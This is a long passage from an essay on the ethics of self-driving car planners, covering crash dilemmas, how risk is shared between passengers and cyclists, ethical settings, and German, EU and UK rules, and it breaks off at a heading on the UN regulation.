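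Keeling applies this to the view that avoiding harm is all that matters in a collision. A motorcyclist is skidding across the road towards a crowd on the pavement. The car can brake and let the motorcyclist hit and kill the pedestrians, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving the crowd. If only total harm counted, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks it is allowed to brake, and concludes that the difference between doing harm and allowing it matters too. A cost function that only sums harm can't represent that difference, so a reviewer can learn something about the planner by running this case, even if the crash never happens.

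Keeling also replies to the objection about uncertainty. A planner that weights outcomes by their probability also needs a moral value for each outcome. Dilemmas set one probability to 1, so we can learn only about the values from them, but somebody has to settle those values before the planner can use the probabilities.

Davnall doesn't think the two parts separate so neatly. One of her examples, borrowed from the legal scholar Barbara Fried, is a city that decides to build a stadium. Any large building project carries a small risk that a worker will die, and most people accept this as long as the builders take proper precautions, but very few would accept one worker's certain death in exchange for a season of sport. Judgments about certain deaths are therefore a poor guide to what people owe each other when the risk is small.

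Keeling's reply works for deciding which features should count, such as age, helmets or the difference between killing and letting die. It is much weaker for deciding how much each should count when the probabilities are small, and a planner needs both answers. Keeling doesn't want dilemmas built into the planner either. He accepts that a program that takes in a dilemma and returns a verdict would need knowledge the car doesn't have and explicit rules that learned systems don't use.

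Philosophers have not settled whether it is useful to compare self-driving car crashes to the trolley problem. Nyholm (2023) still called the comparison's value controversial in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, seven years after his 2016 paper with Smids.

### Rare events and implied answers

The objection that crash dilemmas are rare is weaker for a fleet than for a single driver. If a true dilemma came up once in 100 million miles, most people would never encounter one in a lifetime of driving. Waymo's cars would have encountered two or three in their first 270 million driverless miles. Self-driving cars would encounter about 30,000 a year if they drove all of the roughly three trillion miles that Americans drive each year.

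The planner will also do something in each of these dilemmas. *Driving on autopilot*, an annotated edition of a 2016 study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, points out that the software needs decision rules for such situations even if they never arise. In an explicit planner, the ordinary weights already determine what the car will do. Suppose that in the tunnel problem, hitting the wall would do the belted passenger harm of 0.1, and hitting the child would do the child harm of 0.6. A planner that weights both people equally will swerve. It will hit the child only if it weights harm to the passenger more than six times as heavily as harm to the child. An engineer who set those weights for city traffic has therefore answered Millar's question, even if they never considered the tunnel problem. Nobody can read the answer off a learned planner, but running it in simulation will show what it does.

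Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, turn from dramatic crashes to small shifts of risk. A bull bar, a metal frame on the front of a vehicle, protects the vehicle but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian. It is often impossible to tell whether a particular pedestrian would have survived without it, but over many collisions the extra deaths show up in the statistics. A planner's settings can have the same kind of effect. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, describe the resulting "statistical trolley", in which some accidents become unavoidable if a traffic situation occurs a million times, and the software's policy influences who the victims are.

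In Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem*, Rahwan therefore calls the trolley problem "an abstraction to capture the presence of trade-offs" and gives lane position and aggressive overtaking as everyday examples. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Lin, who wrote the case of the girl and the grandmother, also argued that following distance and the way a car passes cyclists are moral choices. Critics of dilemmas choose much the same examples, so the two camps agree about ordinary driving more than the argument over trolleys suggests.

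### Goodall's proposal

Goodall's 2016 paper treats a crash dilemma as the extreme end of risk management, the kind of calculation that the Google patent applies to a blocked traffic light. In one example, a car detects a pedestrian on the pavement with 90 per cent confidence and estimates a 70 per cent chance that she will run into the road. If it stays in its lane, there is therefore a 63 per cent chance that someone will be in its path. It also estimates a 98 per cent chance that its blind spot is clear, so if it changes lanes, there is a 2 per cent chance that another vehicle is in the way. As these probabilities approach 0 or 1, the case becomes a trolley problem.

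The method needs a common scale to compare unlike outcomes. Goodall cites American government figures from 2015 that value preventing one death at $9.4 million and an hour of a traveller's time at $13.30. In the invented cyclist example, if the worst possible injury is counted as a death, the close pass adds about $70 of risk compared with waiting and saves 22 cents of the passenger's time. The wide pass adds about $80 of risk and saves slightly less time, so waiting is clearly the best option.

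If the car can't wait, the close pass comes out about $9 better than the wide one in the calculation, although it puts eight of its nine millionths of risk on the cyclist. Goodall recognises this weakness. Classical risk management treats all lives as equal but ignores who benefits from the risk and who agreed to it. He borrows the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's advice to identify who is exposed to a risk, who gains from it and who decides. In the close pass, these are the cyclist, the passenger and the company that built the planner.

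Goodall also warns against using the official value of a life when death is nearly certain. That value is a guide to spending on safety and doesn't entitle anyone who pays $9.4 million to kill somebody. He suggests that the weight on a death should rise faster than its probability. A planner built this way would treat one certain death as worse than a million separate one-in-a-million risks of death, though the expected number of deaths is the same. That seems to match most people's view of the stadium case. Under this weighting, engineers also can't get the weight for everyday risks by scaling down an answer to the trolley problem.

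### Between a truck and a cyclist

Lane position is a good test of whether using probabilities removes the moral question. A self-driving car might have a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. If moving 30 centimetres to the right lowers the passenger's risk by 3 millionths and raises the cyclist's by 2 millionths, the total falls by 1 millionth. A planner that minimises total risk will therefore move over.

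On any one trip, almost certainly nothing happens. Over a million such trips, the company should expect three fewer of the worst possible injuries among passengers and two more among cyclists. If every extra injury is of that severity, the chance that the policy injures no cyclist is about 14 per cent over a million trips and about two in a billion over ten million. Whoever chose the lane position has made it almost certain that some cyclists will be badly hurt so that a larger number of passengers will not be. This is very close to the bystander's choice at the switch, except that nobody can identify the victims in advance.

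The uncertainty still makes a moral difference. A risk of 2 millionths is small enough that a reasonable person might accept it as part of sharing a road, particularly someone who rides in self-driving cars as often as they cycle and so gains on balance. But the same people may bear it repeatedly. A commuter on the cyclist's side of this manoeuvre 200 times a year takes on an extra annual risk of 400 millionths, or 1 in 2,500, while a passenger who never cycles only gains. Replacing certain deaths with probabilities spreads the moral question over many people and trips, but makes it easier to answer only if the risks and benefits are also spread fairly.

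In an everyday case, the car also has more options, such as dropping back until the truck has gone, which takes a few seconds and may remove most of both risks. It is also no longer clear what counts as leaving things alone. Lawlor's rule against swerving into other people works when the car was already on a particular path, but every position in a lane puts some risk on somebody. A reviewer has to choose a reference position, such as the middle of the lane, before saying that the car *shifted* risk onto the cyclist.

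The planner may not detect the shift in risk. Tolksdorf and colleagues found that most published methods calculate risk only from the car's perspective or assume that everyone involved faces the same risk. With either approach, the planner could treat the move away from the truck as simply an improvement.

Krügel and Uhl put a similar choice to a representative sample of Germans. Participants moved a self-driving car sideways between two other road users, in 99 steps. The instructions said that any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position made a collision least likely, so people who thought only about avoiding crashes would have left the car there. On average, participants moved it towards the vehicle with fewer people in it, by about two steps for each extra passenger on the other side. They also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant.

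Participants chose similar positions when they imagined themselves in the self-driving car, even though those positions raised their own risk. Earlier surveys, in which deaths were certain, had found that people want to ride in cars that protect their passengers whatever the harm to others. The results may differ partly because it is easy to be generous when the risk is tiny and hypothetical. The researchers also excluded more than half of the 4,104 people who began the newer survey because they failed a comprehension check. Still, the results suggest that people see the choice of lane position as a moral question, and that their answers to crash dilemmas don't simply carry over to it.

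### Choosing the cases for a test set

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* argues that using dilemmas to validate driving software misapplies them, because philosophers never designed them for that purpose. This is right about using dilemmas as pass-or-fail tests, since a car that gives the approved answer to the tunnel problem may still routinely overtake cyclists too closely.

A practical rule is to use about nine everyday cases for every dilemma and to keep the two sets of results separate, with the everyday results deciding whether the system passes. The exact ratio is a matter of judgment, but everyday cases should dominate because they account for nearly all the risk that a planner distributes. A reviewer can select them by multiplying how often a situation occurs by how much risk the planner can shift in it. This method favours overtaking cyclists, lane position, following distance,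 merging and blind crossings. Some everyday cases should include a slower third option, to check that the planner finds it.

The dilemmas test the planner's criteria and weights. They work best in pairs that differ in one feature, as they did for Foot. The reviewer runs the case of the two motorcyclists, then moves the helmet from one rider to the other and runs it again. If the car changes its target, the planner is using the helmet to choose whom to hit. This test doesn't require anyone to agree on which motorcyclist the car should hit. The same method works for age or the number of people in the car. Combining the dilemma results with other driving results in a single score would be a mistake, because good results on the dilemmas could then offset bad driving around cyclists.

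The set should also include an everyday counterpart to each dilemma. For the tunnel problem, this is an approach to the same tunnel with no child in sight. The reviewer records the car's speed at the point where it could no longer stop in time.

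## Who should set the ethical criteria

A test set gives results such as a passing distance or a speed at a tunnel entrance, but somebody has to decide which results are acceptable. The candidates are the manufacturer, the passenger, the legislature, an expert commission and the public.

Whoever sets the ethical criteria makes decisions about ordinary driving as well as crashes. Himmelreich (2020), in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, gives the example of left turns across oncoming traffic. A fleet could avoid the danger of these turns by driving round the block, but its passengers' trips would take longer.

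### The manufacturer

At present the manufacturer usually sets the ethical criteria. Tolksdorf and colleagues note that balancing safety, efficiency and ethics falls mainly on the vehicle's designer. This is reasonable because the company knows what its sensors can detect and how reliable its predictions are, and it may have to pay if the car injures someone.

The developer also has to decide whether safety or legality comes first, because the technology doesn't settle it. According to a letter in *How Driverless Cars Think* (Issues in Science and Technology), when the surrounding traffic is speeding, the safest way to drive may be to speed too.

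However, understanding a system doesn't give a company authority over the people it endangers. Himmelreich argues by analogy that even if everyone agreed eating meat was wrong, a private company might have no right to regulate it. The company's incentives are also a problem. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) argue that because passengers choose which car to buy or rent, competition will push manufacturers to protect them at pedestrians' expense. Liability counters this only to the extent that compensation costs more than losing customers.

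Himmelreich argues that companies should democratise decisions that affect people's liberty, safety or opportunities, through regulation, stakeholder participation or public deliberation. The company would still do the engineering but would share those decisions with outsiders. This works only if outsiders can change the result, because a company that can ignore a consultation is still in charge.

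### The passenger and the ethical knob

Jason Millar, who devised the tunnel problem, describes technology as a moral proxy, meaning that it makes moral choices on somebody's behalf. In the tunnel problem, the passenger may die because of a choice a designer made years earlier. Millar therefore wants designers to build in options "allowing the choice to be left to the user", as Contissa and colleagues quote him. In the online poll about the problem, 44 per cent of respondents wanted the passenger to decide and 33 per cent wanted lawmakers to.

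Contissa and colleagues described one such option, an "ethical knob" with three settings. The altruistic setting always puts other people first, the egoistic setting always puts the passengers first, and the impartial setting minimises deaths.

There is a legal argument for letting passengers choose a car's ethical setting with a knob. Many legal systems excuse a person who harms someone else to escape a serious danger that they did not cause. A human driver who stays on course to save their own life can use this defence, even if several pedestrians die. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance is in no danger and may not be able to use it. If the passenger sets the knob, the defence may apply again, though the passenger could still owe compensation and would probably pay a higher insurance premium for a setting that puts their own life first.

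Real outcomes are uncertain, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous knob. The passenger picks a weight *x* between 0 and 1 for their own life, and other people's lives get 1 − *x*. For each option, the car multiplies the weight of the person at risk by their probability of death, then chooses the option with the lower score. Suppose *x* is 0.6. If swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing the passenger and going straight has a 90 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian, swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying were 70 per cent, going straight would score 0.28 and the car would hit the pedestrian, although an impartial car (*x* = 0.5) would still swerve.

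At an extreme setting, such as *x* = 0.95, the car will kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10 per cent chance of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal and leave each legal system to decide how selfish a setting may be. A manufacturer whose knob allowed settings beyond that limit would be liable along with the passenger.

Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, objects to letting passengers choose their car's ethical settings because the other people affected have not consented. In his example, a passenger can presume that a delivery driver agrees to bring a pizza for wages, but not that the driver agrees to die so that the passenger's car avoids hitting the back of a truck. Legal limits on these settings reduce the problem but don't remove it. With such limits, the legislature makes the main decision and the passenger chooses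 only within the permitted range.

Another weakness is that a single knob can't specify how to divide risk among people outside the car. In the cyclist example, if the car can't wait, and *x* applies to the passenger's risk and 1 − *x* to everyone else's, the close pass beats the wide one whenever *x* is above 0.4, which includes the impartial setting. A passenger who wanted to spare the cyclist would have to turn the knob well towards altruism, because it gives the cyclist's risk and the oncoming driver's the same weight.

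### What people approve of and what they would buy

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) used six online surveys, with 1,928 participants in all, to examine whether passengers would choose selfishly. They recruited Americans between June and November 2015 through Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant received 25 cents. The researchers dropped those who failed an easy question about the traffic situation, typically a tenth of the sample.

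The first three surveys were mainly about morality. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Asked how cars should be programmed, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), they gave a median answer of 85. In the second survey, of 451 people, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved. In the third, 259 people imagined themselves in the car with someone else, such as a family member, and still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the scale.

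But people in the third survey also rated how likely they were to buy such a car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the respondent and their relative. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for use in a car they would buy themselves.

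The last two surveys covered regulation. The 376 people in the fifth were more willing to see the law enforce self-sacrifice by algorithms than by human drivers, but their average willingness was below the midpoint of the scale in every version. Among the 393 people in the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such government regulation and 21 with it.

Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that regulation might be necessary but counterproductive, because delaying the adoption of safer cars could cause more deaths than the regulated algorithm prevented. They also said that their sample might not represent Americans generally, that their scenarios left out uncertainty and that opinions on such a new issue could change.

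I think the gap between what people approve of and what they would buy is believable, since it appeared in two surveys with different methods. The figures for regulation are weaker evidence about today's market. Participants had to imagine buying a car that wasn't yet for sale while reading a vivid description of their own death. Driverless cars have since reached the public mainly as taxis, and passengers don't know how the planner weighs their lives.

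### The legislature and a mandatory setting

Suppose that passengers do choose selfishly. Anna and Ben each own a self-driving car, and once a year each car has to choose between accepting a risk of 4 millionths for its own passenger and putting 10 millionths on the other car's passenger. A *shared* setting accepts the smaller risk and a *protective* setting passes on the larger one. The table gives their yearly risks in millionths, with invented numbers:

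| | Ben chooses shared | Ben chooses protective |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna chooses shared** | Anna 4, Ben 4 | Anna 14, Ben 0 |
| **Anna chooses protective** | Anna 0, Ben 14 | Anna 10, Ben 10 |

Anna lowers her risk by 4 millionths if she chooses the protective setting, whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. But if both choose it, each ends up with a risk of 10 millionths instead of 4. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, after the story of two arrested robbers who each gain by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept quiet.

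Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that letting people choose their own ethics settings would lead to more deaths. As Bracanović recounts their argument, people who start with a moral setting will realise that selfish people are taking advantage of them and switch, until nobody is willing to make a sacrifice. No individual can fix this alone, so Gogoll and Müller argue that the state should impose a single setting through an industry standard that binds manufacturers. That setting would minimise harm for all the people affected.

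Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarises a numerical example in which three people travel in two cars and each is equally likely to be in either. If two people are in one car and one is in the other, a car that minimises deaths always sacrifices the single traveller, so one person dies. Suppose instead that each car protects its own occupants and is equally likely to face the choice. Half the time the pair's car kills one person, and half the time the single traveller's car kills two, for an average of 1.5 deaths. Making the death-minimising setting mandatory therefore lowers each person's chance of dying from a half to a third, so even a selfish person should vote for it.

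The argument depends on everyone being equally likely to be in either car. In this example, someone who always travels alone dies every time under the mandatory setting but only half the time under selfish settings. They may still have a duty to accept the mandatory setting, but it isn't in their interest.

The self-interest argument also doesn't work between passengers and cyclists. In the table, Anna accepts some risk for Ben's sake because he does the same for her, but a cyclist has no setting to change. If Anna meets only cyclists and never cycles herself, the shared setting raises her risk from 0 to 4 millionths and she gets nothing in return. The case for protecting cyclists has to rest on fairness, and the public includes many people who will never ride in these cars.

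A mandatory setting could also lead to more deaths by discouraging people from buying driverless cars. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan for *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (2022). At the start, 74 per cent of the British and 82 per cent of the Japanese participants said they were likely to buy a driverless car. When the researchers specified a single setting for all cars, these figures fell to 47 and 60 per cent even under the most popular setting. The researchers conclude that offering a choice of settings, at least at first, might save the most lives.

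A small fall in the uptake of self-driving cars can outweigh the benefit of a mandatory ethical setting. Suppose that, over some distance, human-driven cars would injure 100 people, self-driving cars with personal settings 20, and self-driving cars with a mandatory setting 19. If 74 per cent of traffic is self-driving, personal settings lead to about 41 injuries. If a mandatory setting reduces that share to 47 per cent, the total rises to about 62. A drop of only one percentage point in uptake would cancel the benefit of the mandate.

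I am less sure that the drop would happen. The survey's opening question did not mention settings, and the researchers never asked how likely people were to buy a car with a choice of settings. Some of the drop may come just from making people think about a fatal crash. Takaguchi and colleagues also found less selfishness than the prisoner's dilemma assumes. Given a choice, 46 per cent of the British participants preferred to buy a car that saved the most lives, and 57 per cent of the Japanese participants preferred one that saved pedestrians. But when they imagined young relatives riding in the car, 57 per cent of the British participants wanted it to save its occupants, so the answers depend a lot on how the question is asked.

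Bracanović rejects mandatory settings as well, partly because they replace the passenger's moral judgment with the state's. The German government's ethics commission shares this worry about paternalism. But paternalism usually means restricting people for their own good, and a limit on how closely a car may pass a cyclist restricts passengers to protect the cyclist.

His other objection is harder to answer. A hospital could save five patients by killing a healthy person for organs, but most utilitarians would oppose this because it would make people afraid of hospitals. Cars that sacrifice individuals to save larger groups could similarly make people afraid of the street.

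Bracanović would give cars no ethics setting, meaning no rule for choosing one life over another. This is a sensible limit on what the planner may consider, but it doesn't settle how the car should drive in ordinary situations. A planner that ignores people's ages and how many there are must still decide how much room to leave a cyclist.

### Experts and the public

An expert commission could base the criteria on moral theory and so avoid copying people's worst habits. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the view that driving software based on moral theory might behave better than people, because human behaviour reflects prejudice, ignorance and egoism. But experts don't agree on which theory to use. Himmelreich adds that even if one theory were correct, it would not follow that anyone should impose its answers, because people should have some freedom to act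 on their own beliefs, including mistaken ones.

Bracanović imagines a committee that can freeze time just before a crash and deliberate without a time limit. He thinks it would still wrong the people it sacrificed, because it never consulted them. That objection seems right to me for a committee with the final say, but weaker for a commission that only advises, since a legislature can reject its advice and voters can replace the legislature.

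The public has a claim to set the criteria that no other candidate has, because it includes everyone at risk. Unlike passengers, who can refuse to ride in a car whose settings they dislike, cyclists can't choose which cars they meet on the road.

Asking the public what it wants is not enough to set the criteria. Himmelreich cites studies in which drivers' willingness to yield at a crosswalk varied with the pedestrian's race, and planners should not reproduce that bias. *Machine Ethics* (2023) compares following the majority to a school curriculum that tells children to imitate whatever most people do. A vote could also let drivers shift risk onto cyclists, who are fewer.

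One answer is to use public opinion as evidence in deliberation. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (2021) proposes a deliberative process that draws on data about public attitudes but can reject a popular preference if it conflicts with well-supported principles. Another answer is to let certain people control specific settings. *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students* (2024) raises the possibility that pedestrians, as well as passengers, might set some driving parameters. For example, the residents of a street might decide how slowly cars should pass its school.

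### Reasons that everyone can accept

Whoever decides, some people will be subject to a rule they disagree with. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2017) notes that a state can end a prisoner's dilemma by threatening people who don't cooperate, but that liberals want a morally defensible reason for the threat.

The theory of *public reason*, on a definition quoted in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, requires a society to be able to justify its laws and institutions to every member from some shared standpoint. A rule that makes sense only to utilitarians, or only to members of one religion, fails this test. The reasons must be acceptable to *reasonable* people, but not everyone has to agree. Reasonable people are roughly those whose outlook is coherent and compatible with basic liberal values such as tolerance and respect for individual rights.

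Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, apply the American philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason to self-driving cars. The first step they propose is to find out which relevant beliefs all reasonable citizens share, which takes surveys as well as philosophy. Such beliefs might include a right to mobility and a rule that nobody may impose a serious health risk on others. These conflict, so the next step is to adjust them until they fit together. Several combinations will usually be possible, and Brändle and Schmidt argue that society should adopt the most plausible one and stay open to revising it.

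Brändle and Schmidt give two main reasons for this approach. People who accept the justification for a rule have no reason to overturn it when they gain power, so the rule is stable and engineers can rely on it. The approach also respects people's political autonomy, because they live under rules they could have reached from their own beliefs.

Public reason would quickly exclude some arguments in the cyclist example. A manufacturer couldn't defend the close pass by saying that its customers matter more, because cyclists have no reason to accept that. It could argue instead that everyone benefits when traffic keeps moving. A cyclist might accept this as a reason and still deny that saving one passenger a minute justifies 7 millionths of extra risk. I doubt that shared beliefs are precise enough to settle that number. Brändle and Schmidt recognise that we can be wrong about how much weight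 people give to a shared belief.

The main positions differ on how much morality should constrain the choice of criteria. In his 2018 paper on mundane driving, Himmelreich calls for a compromise between people with different values and treats the problem as more political than moral. Keeling agrees that a solution needs broad acceptance, but sees no reason why one based on moral principles couldn't get it. He also thinks a society could collectively choose an immoral rule, and that its immorality would be a reason to reject it. Brändle and Schmidt want to combine the two positions by starting from moral beliefs people already share. They think a mere bargain would last only until the balance of power changed.

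In *Autonomy, Community, and the Justification of Public Reason*, Andersson argues that two recent attempts to justify public reason, one from political autonomy and one from political community, will often become reasons to oppose it in realistic circumstances. If Andersson is right, this weakens one of Brändle and Schmidt's two reasons, though the argument from stability might still hold.

For someone who has to write criteria now, public reason is probably most useful for ruling out bad reasons for a rule before anyone argues about the numbers. It works whichever body writes the criteria.

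### Three separate powers

Much of the disagreement about who should decide comes from treating the decision as a single one. Someone has to choose the principle, someone has to turn it into numbers for the planner, and someone has to judge particular cases afterwards. The same body need not do all of this. In the cyclist example, these powers currently lie as follows:

| Power | What it decides here | Who holds it today |
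|---|---|---|
| Choosing the principle | Whether a passenger's saved time can justify extra risk to a cyclist | The manufacturer, since no traffic rule covers it |
| Fixing the numbers | The gap to the cyclist and the weights on risk and delay | The manufacturer, apart from the legal ban on crossing the line |
| Judging a case afterwards | Whether a particular pass was acceptable | Police and regulators if the car crosses the line, a court if an injured cyclist sues, and otherwise the manufacturer |

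The legislature has the best claim to choose the principle, because it can bind every manufacturer and answers to people who never ride in the cars. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), who worked at the self-driving company nuTonomy, specified the car's behaviour as a set of rules ranked by priority. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, they similarly suggest that national regulation based on public debate would ideally set the priorities between conflicting rules, and developers would resolve any remaining ambiguity.

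Ambiguities in the law can matter a great deal. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (2022) notes that Germany's law forbids weighing people by personal characteristics in an unavoidable crash but doesn't say whether jaywalking counts as such a characteristic. Choosing numerical limits leaves even more room for interpretation. Suppose a legislature decides that overtaking must not put undue risk on cyclists. If one manufacturer sets the limit at 10 millionths of added risk, its cars can make a close pass that adds 7. If another sets the limit at 5, its cars have to wait or find another way past. Both manufacturers could say that they were following the law.

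Engineers need to help set these numerical limits, because a limit that the planner can't measure is useless. But they shouldn't set them alone or in private. A regulator could approve the limits, or at least require the company to publish them.

Even if a car learns the numbers from data, the question of who decides them remains. Censi and colleagues suggest that a car could learn its minimum distance from obstacles this way to fit the local driving culture, with safety rules taking priority. If a manufacturer applied this to cyclists in a city where drivers pass them closely, those drivers would in effect decide how much room the car leaves.

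Whoever judges cases should be independent of whoever chose the numbers, and the present arrangement is weakest for the cyclist on this point. In the example, a close pass breaks no rule and almost never injures anyone, so the police, regulators and courts have no reason to examine it. The cyclist may complain, but the company holds the log. A regulator could change this by requiring operators to report their passing distances, including those from trips without incident.

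## What governments have already decided

Governments have already settled some ethical questions about self-driving cars, but mostly ones that rarely arise. Germany and the European Union forbid a planner from using age or sex to choose between people in an unavoidable crash. None of the main rules sets how much extra risk a car may impose on a cyclist to save its passenger a minute.

The rules also differ in legal force. A company can ignore an ethics commission's advice, but it must obey traffic laws and *type-approval* rules. Type approval means that an authority must approve a vehicle model before the manufacturer may sell it.

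### Germany

Germany's transport ministry appointed an Ethics Commission of 14 experts under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), sets out 20 rules, none of them legally binding.

Under these rules, the state should license self-driving cars only if they do less harm than human drivers. When a crash is unavoidable, the software must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. It must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and it must not offset one victim against another. However, the commission accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

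The ban on offsetting victims is hard to reconcile with the permission to reduce injuries, because a planner designed to reduce injuries will sometimes hit one person to avoid hitting two. One way to reconcile them is to distinguish a policy set in advance, which can lower everyone's risk, from a last-second decision, which sacrifices a particular person. This distinction is weak for software, since its last-second decision just carries out the policy. The commission thought that true dilemmas depend too much on the circumstances for anyone to write a satisfactory rule in advance.

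In July 2021 the German parliament made part of this binding in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. A self-driving car must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If every option would harm some protected interest, the system must consider how important each interest is and give human life the highest priority. If every option would endanger someone's life, it may not weigh the lives by personal characteristics.

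Engineers who write an explicit planner can largely meet the last requirement by leaving age and sex out of the harm model, as Geisslinger and colleagues did. A learned planner is less certain to meet it, because the network may pick up such differences from camera images without anyone intending it.

The Act leaves many decisions to the manufacturer. Section 1e contains nothing about the number of people at risk, which the commission had discussed, and it doesn't rank passengers against people outside the car. Its rule on personal characteristics applies only when danger to life is unavoidable. In the cyclist example the car can wait, so the rule doesn't apply.

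Section 1e's requirement that the car obey traffic law has more effect on ordinary driving. If a car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely, and a human supervisor may then approve another manoeuvre. The planner therefore may not decide by itself to cross a solid line to leave more room when passing.

The manufacturer must declare to the Federal Motor Transport Authority that the car meets the requirements of section 1e. The car's keeper must store data about events such as crashes, near-crashes and unplanned swerves. A planned close pass is probably not one of these events, so the authority might never learn of it.

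### The European Union

The European Commission has produced both advice and binding law. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by an expert group, contains the advice. About half of its 20 recommendations concern data and algorithms, but several cover how a car should drive.

The group wanted self-driving cars to reduce physical harm without putting any category of road user at greater risk than conventional driving does. It also recommended correcting existing inequalities. Cars may need to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as other people. Cars should also adapt to vulnerable road users rather than require the reverse.

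The group thought that a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash could be acceptable if it followed from how the car distributes risk all the time, provided that this distribution improves safety and equality between road users. An engineer following this advice would first set the weights for everyday driving, then check what they imply for the tunnel problem. The group did not specify the weights or recommend a list of verdicts for crash dilemmas.

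It also raised the question of when a self-driving car should be allowed to break a traffic rule, and whether changing the rule would be better. The wide pass is one such case.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), most recently amended in March 2026, sets binding type-approval requirements for fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a parking facility. These vehicles must be free of "unreasonable risk", meaning the overall risk to their occupants and other road users must not exceed that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations.

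Because the regulation's definition uses the word *overall*, a fleet that sharply cut total injuries but doubled injuries to cyclists would comfortably meet it. The same fleet would fail the expert group's test.

The technical requirements in the regulation's second annex, as adopted in 2022, go further in emergencies. When danger to life is unavoidable, the driving system may not weigh human lives by personal characteristics, much as in Germany. It also may not put the lives of people inside the vehicle ahead of those outside, which seems to rule out any setting of the ethical knob that favours the passenger. The car's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should also take account of how vulnerable the people involved are.

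The manufacturer still chooses the weights, but it has to document its approach. The European Commission requires a description of the safety concept, the acceptance criteria and the test scenarios, and a statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks. Its regulation includes lane choice, gap acceptance and overtaking in the driving task, so an approval authority has good grounds to ask about them, but it doesn't have to ask how these decisions divide risk.

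### Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a car for driverless use if it can travel "safely and legally" by itself. The Act requires the transport secretary to issue a statement of safety principles, to have particular regard to it when authorising a vehicle, and to report every year on how well the fleet meets the principles. The statement must aim to ensure that self-driving cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that they make roads in Great Britain safer.

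In June, the UK government published ten draft principles for self-driving cars (Department for Transport, *Automated vehicles*, 2026). Most describe good driving, such as keeping control of the vehicle, anticipating hazards and behaving predictably. The first is that cars should follow traffic law and the Highway Code. Part of the Code is advice, so the draft would give some of that advice weight in deciding whether a car may drive at all.

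Two of the principles affect how the planner treats different people. The sixth is that cars should improve road safety for everyone, which includes minimising risk to occupants and others and "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". If a risk arises, the car should minimise the potential for harm. The seventh is that cars should interact safely with all road users, with particular consideration for those most at risk, such as pedestrians, cyclists and children.

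The draft doesn't define "disproportionate". Doubling cyclists' injuries would surely qualify. It is much harder to say whether the close pass does, since it adds only 7 millionths to the cyclist's risk, or whether it should be compared with waiting or with what a human driver would have done.

In 2025 the government proposed the sixth principle under the name "equality and fairness" and asked for views. The companion summary of responses, also published under the title *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports that 85 per cent of the 59 people and organisations who answered the question supported it. Opponents argued that fairness was irrelevant to road safety, or that the coming UN rules already covered it. The draft kept much of the content but removed the word "fairness" from the principle. It is still an ethical criterion, though it is now listed among safety principles.

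The government left out three other proposed principles. It considered the ability to drive without human monitoring implicit in the rest, and thought cyber resilience and explainability belonged elsewhere in the regulatory system. It also left passenger wellbeing, software updates and cooperation with investigators to other rules, such as the conditions attached to an authorisation.

Of the 61 respondents who gave a view on leaving out the three principles, 61 per cent agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. Some critics told the Department for Transport that dropping explainability could weaken ethical oversight of safety decisions and make fairness harder to ensure. That objection is especially strong for the sixth principle, because an authority can't judge whether a car shifts risk disproportionately onto cyclists unless the company can show how the planner treats them. The Act lets the government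 demand data, so a lot depends on the details of authorisation, on which the government plans to consult separately.

The government also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport argues that early deployments will be too small to give statistically significant results, that safety varies between types of road, and that collision figures will arrive too late to help with the first authorisations.

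The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. Parliament has to approve the statement before it takes effect, and the government expects the wider framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

### The United Nations regulation

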